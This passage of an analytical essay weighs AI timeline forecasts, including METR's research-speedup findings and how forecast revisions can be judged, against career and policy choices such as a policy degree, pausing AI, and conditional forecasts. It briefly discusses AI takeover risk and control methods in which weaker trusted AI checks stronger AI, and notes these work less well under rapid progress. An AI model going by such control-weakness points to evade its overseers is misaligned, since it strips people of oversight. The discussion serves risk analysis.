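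The slow period may also look slower than it was. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it's unclear whether the graph corrects for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made after the change. The new tokens would not explain the drop in 2026 if the models from that year all use them. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph could come from a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it has little unseen text to test on.

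The data support METR's finding that progress has sped up, but not its guess about the cause. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A company can benefit from years of earlier research all at once, then slow down again after it has used the results.

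### Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), an essay from that September, gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement. Naam has also argued that AI research has diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement takes more work than the last. This has happened in other fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, so chips kept improving at a steady rate only because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

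AI can overcome diminishing returns if it adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, but the better AI also gets work done twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, with the same gains from AI, the doublings take 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, so a speedup alone doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

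METR's result partly answers Naam. Problems presumably got harder at Anthropic during 2026 too, and progress still roughly doubled in speed. If AI caused the speedup, the feedback from AI to AI research has recently been strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. But AI may have started with the parts of research that are easiest to automate, and automating the rest may speed up progress less.

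Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that more computing power for experiments likely also helped make up for the difficulty. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas before training a finished model. More of it would let the same researchers make faster progress, but only while the company keeps buying more. If it caused half of the gain, AI could have caused at most the other half, and AI's contribution would fall from 1.7 to 1.45.

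Tadepalli also objects that METR's report gives people who think superintelligence is far away no reason to change their minds about TED-AI. They often accept that AI could automate AI research soon, but they expect it to need data from other fields that it can't easily collect, and METR studied only AI research. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, and TED-AI then has a 70% chance of following before 2028, the overall probability is 49%, near the middle of the group's range. Someone who accepts everything METR found but puts the second chance at 30% gets only 21%.

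Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work also applies to this forecast. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. The forecasters can reply that the tasks the agents could complete 50% of the time got much longer. They can also reply that AI needn't be reliable to speed up research, because people catch its mistakes, but an SAR has to do the research without those people.

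Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He gives SAR in 2027 a probability somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### When revisions count against a forecaster

The group had moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in each of its 2026 updates. Forecasters should change their estimates when they get new evidence, so the revisions alone don't make the forecasts worthless, as critics may claim. Readers can judge the revisions by their direction and size.

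A rational forecaster can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If Kokotajlo expected next month's evidence to raise a probability from 40% to 50%, he should already have raised it. This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to a median date, which tends to move later as time passes without the technology arriving.

Under this rule, increases can be rarer than decreases if they are also larger. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR before 2029 a 30% chance. There is a 90% chance of a quiet quarter, which would lower the estimate to 27%, and a 10% chance of a dramatic result, which would raise it to 57%. The average of the possible new estimates is 0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 57% = 30%, so the forecaster is following the rule even though most revisions will be small decreases.

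Large increases do have to be rare. Suppose Lifland had given SAR before 2028 a 20% chance in August and 55% in November. (These probabilities are invented, because he published medians, which moved from about 2030 to 2027.) If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 20% chance each, about 20 of them will happen. About 55% of the events whose estimates later reach 55% must also happen, so at most 20/55, or 36%, of the estimates can rise that far. One jump of this size is unremarkable, but a forecaster who makes such jumps on most questions is overreacting.

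The total size of a forecaster's swings gives a more general test. Let *p* be the current probability and *p*′ the next one. Because the average of *p*′ is *p*, the average of (*p*′ − *p*)² equals the average of *p*′² minus *p*². When these differences are added over all the revisions, the middle terms cancel. The last probability is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of its square is just the starting probability. A rational forecaster who starts at *p* should therefore expect the squared changes to add up to

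*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

For a question that starts at 40%, the expected total is 0.24. Two forecasters might reach the same correct answer by different routes:

| Estimates until the event fails to happen | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 0% | 0.055 |
| 40%, 70%, 35%, 75%, 30%, 0% | 0.665 |

The second forecaster moved almost three times as much as expected. On a single question, that could be bad luck, because up to 36% of rational forecasters could move at least that much. If the same forecaster's totals averaged 0.665 over 20 unrelated questions, overreaction would be a much better explanation.

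The AI Futures Project's record is too short for this test, and its published medians often concern different milestones. The direction of its revisions doesn't settle the matter either. A forecaster who overreacts tends to reverse each revision later, while one who reacts too slowly keeps moving the same way. The group reversed direction once and then moved earlier three times in a row. That fits Mowshowitz's complaint that people should have made most of these revisions months before METR's report, but Tadepalli thinks they're updating too quickly. If the next few revisions are towards later dates without strong new evidence, Tadepalli's explanation will look more plausible.

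### What could settle it during 2027

Quarterly forecasts can keep moving for years, but the two sides expect different things within months:

| What to watch in 2027 | If SAR is likely in 2027 | If it is much further away |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speedup, on METR's measure | Rises well above 2 by the summer | Stays near 2 or falls |
| Progress when computing power for experiments grows no faster | Keeps accelerating | Slows |
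| The most important contributions to new models | AI makes them without people | People make them with AI's help |
| Research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | Grow from minutes to days | Stay under a few hours |
| Cause of further falls in pretraining loss | Mostly AI's own ideas | Mostly earlier research and larger computers |

For TED-AI, the most useful evidence will be whether AI improves as fast in fields where nobody can check its work automatically.

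Some of these tests could come early. The full model's median for SAR was February 2027, so several months without SAR after that would be strong evidence against the model, but very little evidence against the method that predicts mid-2028. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028.

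A new measurement of Anthropic's speedup could change people's minds a lot, unlike the questions that barely moved the tournament's participants. Suppose someone gives SAR in 2027 a 45% chance. They think the speedup has a 70% chance of passing 2.5 by June if SAR is coming that year, and a 15% chance if it isn't. Their estimate for SAR would rise to 79% if the speedup passed 2.5 by then and fall to 22% if it didn't.

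Anthropic has agreed to give six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, so METR could repeat the measurement. Outsiders would learn much from it only if Anthropic published more of the evidence, as OpenAI did with its losses. If AI companies deliberately slow down before the end of 2027, as Amodei urged in September, the November forecast's condition will no longer hold and the outcome won't show who was right.

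## Careers and policy: when the date of transformative AI changes the choice

Someone who wants to influence AI policy may have to decide whether to spend two years on a master's degree first. The essay *Timelines to what?* works through this decision and argues that such a person should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and how much influence to expect then. The date when AI reaches a particular level of ability is only part of the answer.

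### A two-year policy degree

The person can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or study for a degree until December 2028 and then start work. The degree makes them 40% more effective until the end of 2036, so a year of work in that period is worth 1.4 with the degree if it is worth 1 without it. After that, the rest of their experience matters more and the degree makes no difference.

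Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and work after that doesn't count. Starting the job now gives seven years of work, worth 7. Getting the degree first leaves five years, worth 5 × 1.4 = 7, so the options are equal. If the technology comes a year earlier, the job is worth more (6 compared with 5.6), and if it comes a year later, the degree is worth more (8.4 compared with 8).

Nobody knows the date to within a year, so the person should weight each possible date by its probability. The table uses an invented distribution with the same median, the end of 2033, and assumes that arrivals come on average in the middle of each period. It counts work only up to the end of 2036, because the options are equal after that.

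| Arrival | Chance | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2033–2036 | 15% | 8 | 8.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 10 | 11.2 |
| Weighted average | | 6.40 | 6.44 |

The degree barely wins, which is also the result that *Timelines to what?* gets from its own distribution.

Using the whole distribution matters more for someone who expects earlier dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later. With these figures, starting work now beats the degree by 5.12 to 4.76, or about 8%. With only Kokotajlo's median at the time, the end of 2030, the margin would be 4 to 2.8, or 43%, because the median leaves out the later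 dates, when the degree is most useful.

### Weighting by importance and influence

Work still matters after AI reaches a milestone, because governments and companies will make only some of the most important decisions shortly before it. They will make others afterwards, including how to use the technology if it turns out to be safe. *Timelines to what?* therefore replaces the arrival date with a distribution of "decision importance" over time, using rough figures that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. In those figures, 60% of the importance falls after 2032, even though the essay takes Greenblatt's forecasts to imply about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031.

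The essay then multiplies each period's importance by the influence that one person could have during it:

| Period | Share of importance | Relative influence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 |

If only importance counts, starting now is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to 2036 and the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is ahead by slightly more than before. If influence counts too, starting now is worth 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree is still worth 63. The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to match starting now.

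The result depends mostly on the assumption that one person's influence before 2029 is 3 times what it is later. If the multiple is *L* instead, starting now is worth 15*L* + 45, which equals 63 when *L* is 1.2. So the person only needs to know whether *L* is above 1.2, not whether it is 2 or 5. The 3 comes from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says the figure could be totally wrong.

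Two main arguments support a high figure. Few people work on the problem now, and many more will if the technology takes longer. People who expect it soon can also direct their work better, because they probably know which companies, methods and politicians will matter.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons on the other side. More time would let people concerned about AI recruit, raise money and learn what works before the critical period. Forethought also estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if full automation of AI research came in 2035 rather than 2027, largely because a rapid change is more likely to leave a few people in control. By this estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in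 the 2027 case.

Forethought still thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may have the most influence if AI comes soon, while donors may have more if it comes later. The would-be student is somewhere in between, because they can start immediately but only in a junior job. Someone with no contacts or experience could have an *L* below 1.2, because they would spend much of 2027 and 2028 learning the work.

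New evidence about dates could also settle the choice without any assumption about influence. Suppose the person responds to the November 2026 forecast by raising the share of importance before 2029 from 15 to 25 and lowering the share for 2029–2036 from 45 to 40. Starting now would then win by 65 to 56, even with equal influence in every period.

### When one option wins at every date

A forecast can't change a choice if the same option is best at every plausible date. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) makes this argument for a pause in developing the most advanced models. Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close since at least 2023, so a new estimate of the date gives her no reason to change her demand for a pause.

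Her conclusion follows if one accepts her view of the risk. Someone less sure of it has to weigh what a pause would give up, which depends on when dangerous AI would arrive. If it is two years away, a pause now gives up little before it starts to protect people. If it is twenty years away, the same pause could delay new medicines for many years by blocking systems that would have been safe.

Some choices in Elmore's own campaign also depend on dates. One reader replied that campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the key decisions, and whether the people in charge will still remember arguments they heard in 2025. The answers affect which politicians to approach and how much to spend on publicity now.

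In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher johnswentworth made a similar argument about research on keeping AI's goals compatible with people's. He estimated that building, testing and deploying the best available idea would take at most 18 months. If advanced AI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should keep looking for better ideas, whether it is 10 years away or 100. The cutoff for training new researchers is about five years, because a talented beginner may need that long to become useful.

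Some readers thought the date also indicates which methods will matter, since AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's. johnswentworth replied that, in that case, researchers should study which kind of AI will come first instead of using the date as a substitute. Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, objected that the argument doesn't extend to policy, where people use forecasts to set their priorities.

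johnswentworth wrote at a time when most forecasters were confident that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months. A researcher who accepts his rule in December 2026 has to take forecasts for 2027 seriously, because they fall inside his limit. The difference between 2040 and 2060 would still be irrelevant.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, extended the argument to governance in 2022. He thought the right actions, such as bringing competent people into government and improving risk assessments, were mostly the same over any reasonable range of dates. *AGI Timelines in Governance* argues instead that a difference of more than a couple of years does affect which strategy is best, though it gives only 60 to 80% probabilities for several of its recommendations. Both can be right, because people who expect different dates may agree that governments need more experts but disagree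 about whether to train students or hire people who are already qualified.

### Actions that take longer than the time left

Even a good plan fails if it takes effect too late. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a law takes three years to pass and automated AI research arrives in 2027, the exact month it arrives makes no difference to legislators, but it may matter to companies that can agree on safety standards within months. Amodei wants companies to do that while governments work on legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

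People often apply this reason too strictly by treating the median date as a deadline. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to be planned, published and noticed. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

In general, if *F* is the chance that the technology arrives before a project pays off, the project has to be at least 1/(1 − *F*) times as valuable as the best immediate alternative. That is 1.25 times as valuable with Ord's 20%, and twice as valuable if the chance is 50%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they take AI into account.

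Many projects also produce something before they peak. Elmore has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029, then spend months finding faster ones that were worse. Suppose a project produces 1 unit of value in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029. A replacement takes the first half of 2027 to find, then produces 2 units a year. Each has produced 3 units by the end of 2028, but by the end of 2029 the original has produced 7 and the replacement 5. The replacement is never ahead, so switching has no advantage no matter when transformative AI arrives.

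### When the milestone is the wrong event

In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that AGI, or even superintelligence, "is certainly here". AI had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Yet most people still had the same jobs and daily routines, and there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier.

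A truck driver deciding whether to retrain therefore needs to know when driverless trucks will be legal and cheap. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will surpass mathematicians would help little with that decision. Similarly, the radiologists' jobs depended on insurance rules as well as on how well AI could read scans.

Ord tries to avoid this problem by choosing an event that would disrupt most plans. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or that doubles the rate of technological progress. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can sensibly plan for from below even though they can't identify the moment they enter it. Disputes about whether AGI has already arrived are mostly about where to draw the boundary, and few decisions depend on the answer.

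Choosing the wrong milestone is a reason to look for a better forecast, since the decision may still depend on a date.

### Noah Smith on the intelligence explosion

In November 2026 Smith argued that people were paying too much attention to whether AI would soon set off an intelligence explosion, a sudden leap in ability as AI improves itself. His argument has four steps:

1. If an explosion is possible, AI will eventually reach the threshold for it. Governments could slow AI if they were frightened enough, but they could not stop it completely.
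2. Slowing progress by half would only postpone the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037.
3. The extra time would not make it safe, because research on controlling AI would fall behind as soon as the explosion began.
4. Even without an explosion, AI is on course to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, so the world ends up in a similar place.

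The first three steps amount to the claim that people have no influence over an explosion, and the fourth is that the outcome is much the same either way. Neither claim implies the other. For example, people could have no influence over which of two very different futures happens.

Smith's claim about influence applies only to the explosion. He accepts that slowing AI might help if progress is steady, because safety research could then catch up. So on his own view, whether a slowdown is worthwhile could depend on the outcome of the debate he wants to set aside. Suppose a slowdown does 4 units of harm either way, and does 10 units of good if progress is steady but none if there is an explosion. Then it does more good than harm on average only if the chance of an explosion is below 60%.

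A delay would also have some value even if it changed nothing else. Smith jokes that people could use the extra years to see their families and try new restaurants. If people have about 40 years left on average, two more years are worth about 5% as much to them as preventing the catastrophe. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, a two-year delay would therefore be worth about as much as cutting that chance by 1 percentage point.

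A two-year delay would be worth more if people used the time well. If each year of preparation removed a tenth of the remaining risk, two years would lower it from 20% to 16.2%. That 3.8-point reduction would have to be weighed against receiving any benefits of the technology, such as cures for diseases, two years later.

Dario Amodei thinks the gain could be much larger. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Companies could use the time to study why models behave as they do, test them for longer and improve their safety procedures. He considers current models a rich source of evidence for this work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good procedures and moderate caution are enough. How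 much risk two years of work would remove is still unknown.

In his August introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith himself had written that a delay could buy time to secure biological laboratories and improve AI alignment. He thought there was a substantial chance that AI would kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, perhaps for a human attacker. Better laboratory security could prevent some of those attacks even if no one can control an intelligence explosion.

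A two-year delay can also change who makes the decisions. An intelligence explosion in 2030 instead of 2028 would happen under the next US administration, not the current one. Forethought expects progress to be slower and more manageable in worlds where AI arrives late, partly because AI is harder to improve in those worlds. A deliberate delay wouldn't make AI harder to improve, so it might not bring all of that benefit.

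### Who is able to slow AI down

Whether people have any influence also depends on whether they act alone or together. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez explains that a company that holds back a model risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. So a single company may be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, even if all the companies together could achieve a lot.

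Governments have a similar problem. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because China would catch up, and that Beijing dismissed the companies' calls as "fearmongering".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that an American slowdown might slow China too. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders, for example by training on American models' outputs or copying proven methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting American computing power would probably shrink the lead without ending it. These estimates are for particular policies,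 and a long halt could turn out differently, but they suggest that one country could gain some time without an agreement.

An individual has far less influence than a government, but can help decide how a government uses the time before transformative AI arrives. A career spent on this can be useful even if it doesn't change the arrival date.

### Steady progress and a sudden leap

Smith's fourth step is more convincing for personal decisions than for safety. Someone choosing a 30-year career may only need to know that AI will surpass people at most office work within 10 or 15 years. Whether it gets there smoothly or in one leap could make little difference.

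The speed of AI progress matters to people trying to keep AI under control, even if AI eventually reaches the same level of ability. Suppose testing a new model and fixing its faults takes three months. Testers can complete 12 rounds if AI takes three years to go from its present level to superhuman ability, but only one if it takes three months. Forethought adds that the best methods for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted AI to check stronger AI. These methods work less well when each model is far more capable than the one before.

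Smith could reply that recent progress has been too fast for careful testing even without an explosion. That would be a reason to worry about steady progress too, but a leap could still add danger.

### Plans for 2027 and for later dates

Ord thinks most people should not commit to either an early or a late date, since well-informed experts have disagreed for years and many are very uncertain themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He warns against two common mistakes in government. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

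Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk give too little attention to projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field. AI governance, for example, was one person's idea when he first heard of it about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of specialists. He also advises against plans that depend too much on current politicians and companies, because others may be in charge by 2035.

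Mowshowitz puts more weight on 2027 than Ord does, but he rejects any plan that would fail if nothing decisive happened that year. A group can avoid such a plan by giving some people urgent work and others long projects, while one person has to do things in an order that works for both early and late dates.

The would-be student has such an option. They could take the job now and study in 2029 and 2030 if the degree still looks useful. On the essay's figures for importance, and assuming half of the 2029–2032 share falls in 2029–2030, the three plans compare as follows:

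| Plan | Equal influence in every period | Three times the influence before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the degree now | 63 | 63 |
| Work now, take the degree in 2029–2030 | 60.5 | 90.5 |
| Work now, never take the degree | 60 | 90 |

Postponing the degree is the best option in the second case and falls 2.5 points short of the best in the first, while taking it now falls up to 27.5 points short. Postponing also gives the student two more years of evidence before deciding. These advantages depend on being able to go back to university later, which is harder for someone with children or a mortgage. A degree taken in 2029 might also be less useful to someone who already has experience.

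Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, recommend something similar for governments. They are unsure whether AI companies will soon automate their own research, or how dangerous that would be. So they want the US to take steps now that would let it slow AI later if necessary, but would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Suppose these steps cost $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if a slowdown is needed. They are worthwhile if the chance of needing one is above 2%, so a government that sees a 10% chance of serious danger from automated research and one that sees a 60% chance should both prepare.

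### Making life decisions with a weak model

Many people rely on published forecasts because few build their own. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objected most strongly to people "basing life decisions" on models as weak as AI 2027's. titotal recommended choosing plans that would still be sensible under extreme uncertainty and avoiding anything that would "blow up in your face" if the forecast was wrong.

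A published reply accepted most of the technical criticism but not the advice. It argued that staying in one's current job is also a bet about the future, usually based on a much vaguer model. It added that people who overreacted to *AI 2027* were hardly the main problem, since most people were doing almost nothing about AI. It also defended the decisions people had actually made, such as saving less for a few years, putting off having children or leaving university to work on AI safety, as reasonable precautions that they could recover from.

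These precautions can do more harm than the reply suggests. Someone who saves $5,000 less each year for three years will have about $62,000 less after 30 years, assuming a 5% annual return. A couple who delay having children for several years may find they can't have them. Leaving university is easier to reverse if the university will take the student back.

The reply's argument about policy work is stronger. If AI will transform the world within a few years, someone might do best to work with the politicians now in power. If it will take 30 years, they might do better to build expertise first. A compromise could work badly in both cases, and then even weak evidence about dates is useful. The reply includes the caveat that acting too early can also damage a campaign's credibility.

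Lifland, who helped build the model, asked what better model people should use instead. Some readers answered that a bad model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted in his textbook that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and anyone who trusted the formal analysis would have been misled. Another reader said that with so much uncertainty, people should consult many models, including some in which progress stalls, and give this one little weight.

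A weak model matters more when a small change in the forecast date would change the decision. Correcting the errors in the *AI 2027* model moved one of its median dates by 27 months. A shift of one year is enough to change the single-date version of the degree decision, so nobody should base that decision on the model. But a student who thinks influence before 2029 is three times as great as it will be afterward would start work now even if the degree made them 90% more effective. For that student, an error of a year or two in the median date matters much less than an error in the estimate of influence.

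### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have called for a pause or a slowdown, partly because of their own November forecast. That forecast is conditional on there being no slowdown, so if people follow their advice, nobody will be able to judge whether the forecast was right.

A forecast without the condition has a different problem, because people's reactions to it can change the probability. Suppose AI research has a 60% chance of being automated in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if governments intervene. If the chance of intervention is 40%, the overall probability is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. But if publishing that figure alarms governments enough to raise the chance of intervention to 80%, the probability falls to 20%, and the published figure is too high.

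The forecaster can sometimes allow for this. Suppose the chance of intervention equals the published probability, *f*. The true probability is then 0.6(1 − *f*) + 0.1*f*, or 0.6 − 0.5*f*, which equals *f* when *f* is 40%. A forecaster who publishes 40% will be correct even after everyone has reacted. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows how governments will respond to a number.

The 40% is also less useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it already includes a guess about what the government will do. The government needs the two conditional figures, 60% without intervention and 10% with it, so that it can weigh the 50-percentage-point reduction against the cost of intervening. Similarly, a driver brakes because they expect to hit the car in front otherwise. That forecast is useful even though the driver never finds out whether it was right.

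Forecasters could abuse such a condition by blaming every failure on a slowdown. To prevent this, they can state in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more safety tests. A pause that short could explain a delay of a few weeks at OpenAI, but it couldn't explain why nobody had automated AI research by the end of 2028.

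People can still test a forecast after companies slow down AI development. If the slowdown starts in June 2027, they can compare the forecast with what AI had done by May. They can also check whether progress depended on what the slowdown restricted. For example, if companies agree to stop using AI for their research and progress hardly changes, AI was contributing less than the forecasters thought.
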